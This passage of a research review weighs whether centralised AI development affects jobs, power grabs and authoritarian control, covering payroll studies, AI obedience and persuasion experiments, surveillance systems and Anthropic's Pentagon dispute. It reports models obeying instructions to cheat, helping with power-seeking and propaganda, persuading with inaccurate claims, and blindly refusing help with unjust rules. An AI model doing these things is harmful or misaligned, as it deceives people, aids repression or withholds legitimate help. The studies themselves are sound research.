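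This pattern doesn't show that concentration alone reduced labour's share, because automation may have both reduced it and helped the large companies grow. In US manufacturing, the four largest companies in an industry raised their average share of sales from about 40.5 per cent in the late 1990s to 43.5 per cent in 2012, while their share of employment stayed fairly flat. Robots became much cheaper and more common over roughly the same period. The first section suggested that AI capability might also lower labour's share and raise concentration at once. Autor and colleagues also studied companies in general, most of which do not sell automation technology.

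### Places with few employers

Concentration among employers gives them another reason to automate. A company that dominates a local labour market has to raise wages to hire more staff. Suppose it pays 100 workers $20 an hour and must offer $20.10 to attract one more. If it pays everyone the same, the extra worker costs $20.10 plus another ten cents for each of the other 100, or $30.10 an hour in total. A machine that does the same work for $25 an hour would save the company money, even though it costs more than the wage. A small company that could hire at $20 would not buy it.

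Azar, Chugunova and colleagues (2023), in *Monopsony and Automation*, tested the effect of employer concentration in 722 US commuting zones, which are groups of counties where most residents also work. They followed employment from 1990 to 2015 and estimated each zone's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries in 1970. They measured progress in robotics by robot adoption in five European countries that were ahead of the United States. This makes it less likely that a local slump in America, rather than robots, explains the results.

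They measured employer concentration in 1990 with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all employers in an industry. It equals 1 for a single employer and 0.25 for four of equal size. A quarter of the zones scored 0.22 or less and a quarter scored 0.44 or more. On average, one more robot per thousand workers reduced employment by about 2 per cent. The effect on employment was about 60 per cent larger at a score of 0.44 than at 0.22, and the effect on hourly wages was 35 per cent larger.

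In the more concentrated zones, the extra job losses mostly led people to leave the labour force. The effect on the unemployment rate was not significantly different, because official unemployment counts only people who are looking for work. Comparing displacement between places by that rate could therefore miss much of the difference.

The study's theory did not guarantee this result. If every employer already automates as much as technology allows, a new robot affects all of them and could eliminate more jobs where employers compete. If only dominant employers have reached that limit, the new robot affects mainly them. Azar and colleagues think their results fit the second case, but they could not test it directly because they had no data on robot adoption in each zone.

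The study provides good evidence that the market power of employers who buy machines can make automation more harmful to workers. The finding would apply to AI developers if they became dominant employers themselves, for instance by expanding into accountancy or law. Otherwise, the effect could occur even in a market with many AI suppliers. It might also strengthen a single supplier's position, since an employer that saves $30.10 by not hiring someone will pay more for AI than one that saves $20.

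### How AI developers have competed on price

The AI market has recently looked more like the competing suppliers in the example than the monopolist. GPT-4 had an early lead, but 16 developers had models rated higher than its original version by November 2024. Korinek and Vipra write that many observers then thought leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of running their models.

A company's share of sales is a poor guide to whether it can charge the monopoly price, especially when competitors are improving quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold services based on OpenAI's models, together took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI, compared with 7 per cent for Google. OpenAI still cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months.

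These prices might not last. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, a few of which survived years of losses and then made high profits. Like Davidson and colleagues, they think rising training costs and AI-assisted research could leave fewer developers, although a growing market could support more. Network effects are weaker than on social media, since ChatGPT doesn't become much more useful to one person when others join.

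If only one supplier in the example survived, the price would rise from $5 to $22.50 and people would again be cheaper for half of the automated tasks. Employers might not rehire everyone who used to do those tasks, because rebuilding a department takes time and money. Competition followed by monopoly could therefore displace more people than monopoly from the start.

Competition among developers may also not lower prices if their suppliers, such as Nvidia, have market power. If expensive chips raised the cost of AI in the example from $5 to $10 an hour, even competing developers would charge $10, and employers would automate 75 per cent of tasks instead of 87.5 per cent.

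### Employment since ChatGPT

US payroll data do not show widespread job losses from AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP for between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. They followed the same companies from January 2021 to June 2026 and ranked occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could do their tasks. After November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 per cent.

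Young workers did much worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 / 110 = 0.81). Older workers had no comparable gap. By the same measure, the shortfall among young workers was 15 per cent in July 2025.

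The 19 per cent shortfall amounts to only a little over 1 per cent of all workers in the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57 per cent of them worked in the two exposed groups in November 2022. The shortfall could still matter a great deal later if employers are no longer training the people who would become their experienced staff.

Companies mainly reduced hiring instead of dismissing more people. The rate at which young workers left or lost their jobs fell in the most exposed occupations, by at least as much as in the least exposed. This is displacement in that machines may be doing work new recruits would have done, even if nobody lost a job to one. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, but the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the highest-paid exposed jobs.

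The decline among young workers also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic data that separate requests for its Claude model to do a task (automation) from requests for help with one. When they considered both kinds of use and total use together, a one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with a fall of about 10 per cent in young workers' employment. Requests for help had no such link, and for workers over 40 they were associated with slightly higher employment. The task model predicts this pattern, but Claude's users may not be typical of workplace AI users.

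### Other explanations for the fall

Other changes could have reduced hiring at the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates, which began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by comparing occupations with similar sensitivity to interest rates. The fall for young workers in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed, stayed at about 18 percentage points. But they measured sensitivity with data from before 2020 that mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so the test may not fully capture how higher rates affected office work.

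Remote work is harder to rule out as an explanation. In a 2026 study of online professional profiles and job advertisements, Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and employment became much weaker once they accounted for working from home. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll data and still found the link. They think the results probably differ because the data do, so the cause remains unsettled.

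Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates halves the relative fall for young workers, from 18 to 9 percentage points. In another version of the sample, the fall shrinks from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. The smaller figures are better if a separate problem has affected graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be especially good at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect.

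The timing is also partly evidence against AI as the cause. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy research institute, cites other studies that find less hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, when ChatGPT was available for only the last month of the year. In the payroll data, exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall could be the end of a pandemic boom. The other 17 took exposed occupations well below their 2018–2019 position relative to the least exposed, and the decline continued after interest rates had stopped rising.

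The payroll sample may also exaggerate the fall, because it over-represents large companies and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers grew by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 in the government's large American Community Survey. The margin of error for the survey estimate runs from a loss of 5.5 points to a gain of 1.1, so the estimate is compatible with no effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators and do not claim that AI caused them. They also cite several 2025 studies that found no widespread fall in exposed jobs.

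### Why these studies cannot isolate centralisation

Most of this research, as Brookings explains, links an occupation's exposure to AI with changes in its employment. Accountants are more exposed than roofers, but both work in an economy with the same AI developers and much the same choice of models, so comparing them can show whether exposure matters but not whether accountants would be better off with one developer or ten.

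Comparing different years doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI had few close competitors in early 2023 and many by late 2024, and the employment gap for young workers widened as competition grew. This fits the pricing example, but AI also became much more capable and cheaper to run over the same period. Employers might have hired just as few graduates if OpenAI had made all that progress alone and kept its prices low.

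Comparing companies that adopt AI with those that do not is difficult too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that adopters may already differ from other companies, that researchers measure AI use poorly, and that one company's adoption can affect jobs at its competitors. Even comparing companies that had privileged access to AI with those that did not would be unreliable. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, for example, but it chose those companies, and they might have grown or cut staff differently from their competitors without early access.

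A more useful case would be a sudden change in the price of AI that affected only some employers, for reasons unrelated to their hiring. A new open-weight model might provide one if it gave an industry that relied on a single closed supplier a cheap alternative, without being more capable than the best existing models. Researchers could then compare hiring there with hiring in similar industries that already had several suppliers. They would still be measuring the effects of a modest change in competition, which might be a poor guide to the effects of a single national project.

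## Experiments and simulation games

Experiments avoid some of the problems that make payroll data hard to interpret, because researchers can change one thing at random and keep the rest the same. Researchers cannot randomly give some countries one AI developer and others ten, so they test single steps in the arguments: whether AI obeys orders that people would refuse, whether it helps users take power and whether it changes people's minds. Simulation games cover more steps at once by putting players in charge of imaginary governments and companies, but they give researchers much less control.

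### Obeying dishonest instructions

A robot army makes a coup easier only if it would carry out orders that soldiers might refuse, as Davidson and colleagues argue it would. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested a much milder version of this claim with a game about cheating. A player sees a die roll in private, reports the result and earns the reported number in US cents. Over ten rolls, an honest player earns 35 cents on average, and one who always reports a six earns 60.

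In the experiment closest to military obedience, 390 people wrote instructions telling an agent how to report die rolls. The researchers gave the instructions to four language models and to 975 other people, who had a financial incentive to comply. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 98 per cent. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead.

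The researchers then repeated the comparison with a tax task, in which participants earned money by sorting numbers and told an agent how much of it to declare for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Human agents carried out about 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully across the two tasks. The models carried out about 95 per cent in the die-roll task and 60 per cent in the tax task. In the die-roll task, the gap remained when the researchers gave each kind of agent the instructions meant for the other, so differences in how people worded their requests to humans and machines did not cause it.

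The difference between 60 and 95 per cent could matter a great deal to a ruler. Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that he needs 60 per cent of his enforcement capacity to obey, and that 40 per cent of his soldiers and police would do so. If 95 per cent of the AI systems obeyed, he would have enough once AI supplied about 36 per cent of the capacity. If only 60 per cent of them obeyed, he would have to replace all his soldiers and police with AI. Cheating for a few cents is a poor guide to real rates of obedience. A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, which makes obedience more likely, but the order may be to shoot civilians, which makes it less likely.

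Köbis and colleagues also tried to make the models refuse. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked better than a general reminder about honesty. GPT-4, the oldest of the four models, was by far the easiest to restrain. A ruler who controlled the system could omit such a ban, so protection would have to come from training that the ruler could not change. All four models are old by 2026 standards, and the experiment does not show how current ones would behave.

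People may also behave worse when they can leave the details to a machine. In another experiment, with 597 participants, 95 per cent of those who reported their own die rolls were honest. About 75 per cent were honest when they had to give a machine an explicit rule for each number, but only about 15 per cent were when they could turn a dial from accuracy towards profit and let the machine work out the rest. A leader who gave an AI system a broad goal, such as preventing disorder, might similarly get abuses that he would hesitate to order explicitly.

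### Helping users take power

Tests of current models bear more directly on authoritarian rule. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) put 576 requests for help to 24 models, half American and half Chinese. The models refused 3.1 per cent of requests to gain power without taking it from anyone, 14.5 per cent of requests to reduce someone else's power and 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from someone else. Refusals of this last kind of request rose from 13.8 per cent when the target was an individual to 41.3 per cent when it was a society. The models gave at least some useful help with the other 59 per cent of requests to take power from a society.

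The 59 per cent figure does not show how often the models would help with a coup, because the requests mentioned no illegal or harmful methods and people can take power legitimately, for instance by winning an election. The researchers sent each request only once, with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. They had another AI model judge the answers, and it agreed with the majority of human raters on 88 per cent of a sample of 60.

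The differences between models are more relevant to centralisation. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent, with no clear difference between American and Chinese models. Someone who only wants advice needs one willing model, so a market with 24 models offers more chances than a monopoly whose model often refuses. But the same variety hinders a ruler whose army runs on several companies' systems, as in the earlier example with two suppliers. Having several developers could therefore make a seizure of power easier to plan but harder to carry out.

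Models may also fail to recognise what they are helping with. *The Dictatorship Eval* tested five models on 138 scenarios in March 2026. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted many direct requests to help with authoritarian projects, while Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.2 refused less often. All five were very compliant when the request looked like routine technical work and only the surrounding material revealed its purpose. The result is provisional because other AI models scored the answers and a planned human check had not yet been done.

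The operator, the organisation that deploys a model, can influence it more than an ordinary user can. *AuAu* (2026) found authoritarian tendencies in all 17 models it covered, from the United States, the European Union, Russia and China. Simple standing instructions from the operator greatly strengthened these tendencies in all but two models. The country a model came from did not predict its results. If these findings hold more widely, a government could get an assistant that favoured its rule without building its own models or relying on a single supplier.

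Training models to refuse more could even help an authoritarian government, because a model that refuses to assist a coup might also refuse to assist resistance after the coup succeeds. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models would help people get round rules that were unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. They collected more than 23,000 responses from 18 models, according to their summary of the study, Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal*. The models overwhelmingly refused to help, though they often suggested objecting openly or using official channels. That advice could be dangerous for someone whose government persecutes critics.

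All these tests probably overstate how well refusals protect against insiders. The testers could change only their requests and instructions to a model, but the director of a single project could also retrain it until it stopped refusing. Refusals might still delay a director who needed other people's help with the training.

### Changing people's minds

A government that can persuade people has less need to coerce them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change in a control group that had chatted with ChatGPT about something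 non-political.

| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

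The debaters lost despite large advantages. They included four world champions, chose the policies themselves and had about eight hours of paid research, with prizes of up to £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person.

Speed seems to have helped the AI by letting it fit in more information. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and participants could hardly tell them apart. In the fourth experiment, which asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, AI also persuaded people to give more than professional fundraisers did. It raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control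 group, compared with 7 pence for the fundraisers.

Most of the effect on opinion faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. One conversation is therefore unlikely to change a country's politics for long. A widely used assistant could repeat its message every day, but the experiment did not test the effect of repetition.

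Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways AI persuasion could concentrate power. Rich campaigns, companies or states might get better systems than their opponents, or suppliers might decide which positions their systems will argue for. Only the second depends directly on the number of developers. If two campaigns talk to the same voters on opposite sides of an issue, and their effects simply subtract, a campaign with AI would gain 4.6 points over an opponent using elite debaters, but nothing over an opponent with equally good AI. If the only supplier didn't let its systems argue for one side, that side would have to rely on people, whereas with several suppliers it could try another.

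Cheap AI could also help small charities and local activists compete with richer opponents, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. The experiment supports neither prediction directly, since no participant heard from two competing AI systems. The participants were also paid volunteers who spent a median of 14 minutes with the AI system, which few voters would do.

Foreign governments can already get some of this help without controlling a developer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models from eight providers using material from real attempts by authoritarian states to influence opinion abroad. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, although some toned down the original claims. The test did not measure whether the models' output persuaded anyone.

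### Job losses and support for democracy

A survey experiment can test whether the prospect of losing work to AI reduces people's support for democracy. Researchers tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that AI will replace many jobs, then ask everyone how much they trust democracy and whether they would support a leader who ignored parliament and the courts. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between their answers shows the effect of the message. Comparing unemployed and employed people could not separate the effect of losing a job from earlier differences between them.

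Such an experiment measures how people respond to a warning, not how they would respond to a year without wages. The warning's effect may also fade as quickly as that of a conversation with a chatbot. Attitudes are only part of the argument, since the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if everyone still firmly supported democracy. To connect the result with centralisation, researchers would also have to vary who owned the AI, for example by telling some participants that one company's AI had replaced the jobs and others that many companies' AI had.

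### Races in the laboratory and around a table

Laboratory race games are the experiments that come closest to the models in which developers give up safety to win. Players earn money for winning and can improve their chances by taking more risk. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses this design, and its title names falling behind as a cause of unsafe choices.

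A game that varied only the number of players would directly test the claim about centralisation and safety. The model by Armstrong and colleagues usually predicts a higher risk of disaster with five teams than with two. If paid players took similar risks in both cases, the model would be missing something about how people compete. If they behaved as predicted, company directors might still act differently when they risked a catastrophe rather than the loss of a small payment.

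Intelligence Rising is a less controlled but much richer game. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing governments and two representing technology companies. In each turn, the teams choose policies, divide their research effort and decide what to keep secret. A facilitator works out the consequences, and whether the most advanced AI is safe depends partly on dice rolls.

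Company teams often told governments that safety was important and then neglected it themselves. No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game. Players sometimes agreed to pause development before AI became that capable, and those games tended to end better. But in the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one team usually broke it. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing its AI.

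The facilitators came to think that nationalisation, especially with an international agreement, solved the coordination problem best. This partly supports the view that centralisation improves safety, though even these games could end in deception and conflict. In the games, nationalisation was common in China. In the United States it usually took the form of a late partnership between the government and companies, and the companies often kept the final decision about deployment. A formal merger may therefore do little for safety if the people who were racing still decide when to stop.

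Some of these results follow from the rules. If several teams deploy the most advanced AI, each makes its own dice roll for safety, and one failure is enough for a bad ending. Adding developers therefore raises the danger, as in the earlier calculation with five independent companies. American teams that tried to nationalise a company predictably found it harder, because they had to pass extra checks representing opposition from Congress or the courts. The designers' observation that governments usually fell behind also reflects a rule that companies race ahead unless governments act early.

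The same three people helped to design the game, ran it and interpreted the results, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge could have pushed the stories in particular directions. The facilitators completed a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Nearly half the games took place in Britain, and at least 39 included players who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Some players may have neglected safety because they believed real companies would, in which case the games show what people interested in AI risk expect companies to do.

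The games contain little evidence about authoritarianism or job losses. Some government teams were still focused on misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons when companies were automating work on a large scale. AI became the decisive issue in an American presidential election in only a few games, near the end. Players often resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Their resistance may reflect a sensible view of competition or, as the facilitators suggest, a failure to imagine an extreme outcome that has precedents such as the East India Company.

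The experiments establish a few individual steps in the scenarios. Some AI models carry out dishonest instructions that most people refuse, many give some help with taking power, and AI can persuade people better than experts can. None of them varies how centralised a whole industry is. Game designers could come closer to testing this by randomly assigning groups to play with one, two or five American companies under the same safety rules, and by using a referee who didn't know what was being tested. The referee would still have to decide how courts, voters and soldiers responded.

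## How governments have used AI for political control

Police forces, armies and city councils already use AI to watch people, pick out suspects and choose targets. Most of these systems are much simpler than the AI discussed in the arguments about coups, but they show how governments get such tools, who supplies them and what happens when people object.

### Six systems in six countries

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems whose purpose was surveillance, predictive policing or control of information. They chose systems with credible evidence of machine learning and enough public documentation in English, and sought a mix of political regimes based on ratings from the V-Dem Institute and Freedom House. They used audits, procurement notices, leaked screenshots and investigative journalism to follow each system through ten stages, from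 the original idea to its current use.

Sania and colleagues treat authoritarianism as a set of practices that any government can adopt, and look for six of them. Coercive capacity is the executive's power to use or threaten force. Accountability erosion is the weakening of oversight, and symbolic safeguards are formal checks that constrain nobody. Information control includes invasive monitoring and manipulation of the news. Anticipatory repression means acting against people before they have done anything, and boundary control means sorting people into groups with fewer rights.

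| System | Place and purpose | Practices found |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States: reading licence plates | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards |
| Live facial recognition vans | Britain: identifying suspects | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam: detecting welfare fraud | Boundary control |
| Lavender | Israel: choosing military targets in Gaza | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, symbolic safeguards, boundary control |
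| Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) | Xinjiang, China: policing, especially of Uyghurs | Coercive capacity, information control, anticipatory repression, boundary control |
| Sfera | Moscow: paying metro fares by facial recognition | Coercive capacity, accountability erosion, information control, anticipatory repression |

Sania and colleagues call a system centralised if the executive controls it and it draws on many sources of data. By this definition, IJOP in Xinjiang and Sfera in Moscow are the most centralised. Officials use IJOP to combine biometric, medical, location and communications data. The Moscow authorities introduced Sfera as a convenience for passengers, but by 2022 police had used it to identify and detain 141 residents for protesting. Police also arrested former protesters before public holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest. A 2022 Russian law limits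 the use of biometric data but exempts the police and intelligence services. Sania and colleagues argue that fewer institutions can veto or constrain centralised systems like these.

Flock Safety's network is the most fragmented. It has cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, and its customers include police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations. Officers must record why they are searching the data, but the reasons they give are often too vague to audit. Federal agencies have used informal sharing arrangements to get round state laws. Responsibility is so widely spread that no single authority could shut the network down. Sania and colleagues conclude from this that fragmented systems also escape oversight, but in a different way.

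The comparison between centralised and fragmented systems is weaker than it looks. Of the six systems, only IJOP and Sfera are in countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies, so the missing checks could come from the regime rather than the system's design. The researchers did not list accountability erosion for IJOP, perhaps because Xinjiang had little independent oversight to erode. They found four of the six practices in each of the centralised systems and three in Flock Safety's. These counts don't measure severity, since a vague entry in a search log counts the same as a list of people for detention.

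Sania and colleagues also conclude that the features that enable authoritarian practices do not vary with regime type. However, Bernard (2026), in *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism*, notices a pattern, with information control and anticipatory repression in the Chinese and Russian systems and symbolic safeguards in the American and Israeli ones. Six cases are too few to be confident in either reading. Sania and colleagues looked only for features that help abuse and left those that prevent it for later work, so they can show that governments could abuse these systems but not how often they do.

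SlimmeCheck, a system that Amsterdam's city government built for its welfare department, suggests what a safeguard might look like. Its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people with non-Western nationalities. After a series of bias audits, officials scrapped it, citing evidence that it performed worse than the procedure it would have replaced. They did so even though the city was developer, operator and regulator at once, the arrangement that worries critics of a single state project. But outside evaluators took part, the city disclosed the results of its pilot, and a welfare department had less at stake than an army would.

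### A centralised system is not centralised development

In the claims about AI development, "centralised" means that few organisations can build the most capable models. Sania and colleagues use the word for a finished system that the executive runs and connects to many databases. A system can be centralised in one sense but not the other. One company developed Flock Safety's network, but thousands of customers operate it. A single security bureau runs IJOP, but several developers contributed to its technology. Private vendors or public-private partnerships were involved in four of the six systems.

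The evidence that IJOP escapes checks therefore does not show that a country with one AI developer would have fewer checks than one with ten. Breaking up the largest AI companies would hardly have affected IJOP, because its builders did not need the best models. The cameras use advanced image recognition, but investigators found that simple written rules determine whom the police detain. Sania and colleagues stress that none of the harms they describe requires more capable AI.

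### Facial recognition and unrest in China

China offers the best data on whether such technology helps a government stay in control. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with 9,267 episodes of local unrest from 2014 to 2020. The episodes come from a database of events extracted from news reports, and include demands and threats as well as protests. The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese companies that produce facial-recognition AI and matched them to the contracts. In one 2018 contract, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

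When unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of this technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the following quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, which suggests police were reacting to it.

A growing city might have both more protests and more money for technology, so Beraja and colleagues also used the weather. Thunder can affect whether people gather, but it does not depend on local politics. They predicted unrest in each prefecture from its weather on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China, then tested whether the predicted unrest led to purchases. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38 standard deviations.

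The effect of the purchases on unrest is harder to measure. Police buy AI in places that already have unrest, so a simple comparison could make the technology appear to cause protests. The researchers therefore compared how prefectures responded to weather that usually brings people out. In a prefecture with an average stock of police AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in such weather raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the stock was one standard deviation higher, the increase was about 0.69, a quarter less. The reduction was more than half where police had also bought many high-resolution cameras, although cameras alone had no such effect.

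The main estimate of a quarter narrowly misses the 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, but meets it when the researchers adjust for differences in population. The stock of AI is not close to random, as the weather is, so police forces that buy a lot of AI may also discourage protest in other ways, which could explain the result. Two checks make this less likely. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no detectable effect on unrest, and accounting for past police hiring barely changed the result. Censors could also have hidden some unrest from the news, although the pattern was similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

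Police departments in China hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of their recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is a small, real example of a government relying less on people who can refuse orders, since it kept order with fewer officers on the street. But it still needed officers to act on what the system found, and Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

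These results support the claim that AI can entrench an authoritarian government, but they count against the idea that this requires centralised AI development. Although the regime's political power was centralised, its police had 28,023 contracts with 1,095 companies, and most of the buyers were local.

The suppliers may have been less independent than their number suggests. Beraja and colleagues point out that even China's most successful entrepreneurs have no protection from a ruler who can violate their property rights. Having many suppliers does not restrain a government if none of them dares to refuse it. The technology they supplied is also much narrower than the AI Davidson and colleagues consider. Having many vendors did not prevent repression in China, but a monopoly on far more capable AI might still make repression worse.

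### What the suppliers gained

Authoritarian demand also helped the industry. After a company won its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, it produced about ten more software products over two years than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 per cent. About five of these were for commercial customers. One reason may be that the contracts gave companies access to large amounts of government data, which they could use to improve other products.

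Companies that won police contracts might already have been better connected or better run. However, their output had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts, and they also outperformed companies with contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The gap between the two groups was about ten products in the main analysis, but only four, and not statistically significant, after controlling for company size and contract value.

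Beraja and colleagues found no sign that contracts for political control concentrated AI development, although such contracts would be a likely way for authoritarian governments to concentrate it. When neighbouring companies won police contracts, companies without contracts did not produce less software, and if anything produced slightly more. The study measured software releases and not market shares, so large companies could still have increased their share of the market, but it does not support the claim that authoritarianism leads to centralisation.

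A first police contract in a restless prefecture also tripled the likelihood that a company would start to export. The researchers identified export deals from company announcements, news reports and a Carnegie Endowment bibliography on AI surveillance in 75 countries. They found only 176 deals among the 7,837 companies, so the likelihood tripled from a low level. They treat exports as a sign that a company's products are competitive abroad, and do not measure how foreign buyers used those products.

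Exports matter to the claim about centralisation because a government that can buy surveillance technology abroad does not need its own AI developers. The seller does not have to be an autocracy either. The same records include German security technology for a bridge in China and an Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police. Whether a democracy merged its AI developers or kept them separate would not change what such a government could import.

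### Amodei's warning about autocracies and democracies

More capable AI could make this kind of control much tighter. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names four tools that would help a government seize or keep power: fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that can make sense of everyone's communications, personalised propaganda and strategic advice. Like Kulveit and colleagues, Amodei argues that autocrats now depend on people who may refuse an inhumane order.

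He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most serious threat, because China combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He ranks democracies with advanced AI next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres and then AI companies. He thinks democracies need AI weapons and intelligence tools to defend themselves, but that officials could bypass the usual safeguards because these tools need so few operators. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

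Amodei would ban democracies from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and would allow autonomous weapons only with great caution. He does not think existing law is enough. He writes that the US government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution. Until now nobody could have sorted through so many recordings, but AI could use them to infer most citizens' loyalties.

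He expects that only equally powerful AI elsewhere could defend against one country's powerful AI, which is a reason to prefer several centres of power to one. But he adds that a balance between countries would not protect the people inside them, because each government could still repress its own population, which would have no comparable AI.

Some of his claims go beyond the evidence. He thinks AI that knew people well and talked to them for years could brainwash many or most of them. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the effect of a single conversation had mostly faded within months, and nobody has tested the effect of years of contact. His ranking is a judgement, and he gives no estimates of likelihood.

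Amodei also has a commercial interest. His first recommendation is to stop selling chips and chip-making tools to China, which would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His second is to supply AI to democratic armies and intelligence services, which Anthropic already does. The Decoder reported that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a data company that helps the US immigration authorities track migrants. Amodei calls it awkward to list AI companies among the threats, and asks for close scrutiny of them. His commercial interest is a reason to look for independent support for his claims. The Chinese data provide that support for surveillance, but not for his ranking of the threats.

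### A supplier that refused

Within weeks, Anthropic was in a dispute with the US government over two of the uses he had discussed. It had signed a contract with the Department of Defense in 2024 and renewed it in 2025. According to ASIS International's *Legal Report*, the contract ruled out using Anthropic's technology for fully autonomous lethal weapons or domestic mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memorandum on the terms of all the department's AI contracts.

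The Pentagon then asked for access to Claude for "any lawful use", and Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. The difference matters because, if recording public conversations is constitutional, as in Amodei's example, a promise to stay within the law might not prevent it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* reported that the Pentagon would not accept any limits set by a private contractor. Talks collapsed in late February, and on 27 February Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and President Trump separately told federal agencies to drop its tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic sues Pentagon over AI blacklisting*. Anthropic sued, saying it could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

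In March a federal judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation. On 27 August she ruled that it was unlawful and violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reported that she found officials had wanted to punish a critic and had no evidence that the company might sabotage its software.

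After the ruling, a Pentagon official insisted that Anthropic was still a designated supply chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The company was also contesting a separate designation under another law, and Axios expected the government to appeal the ruling.

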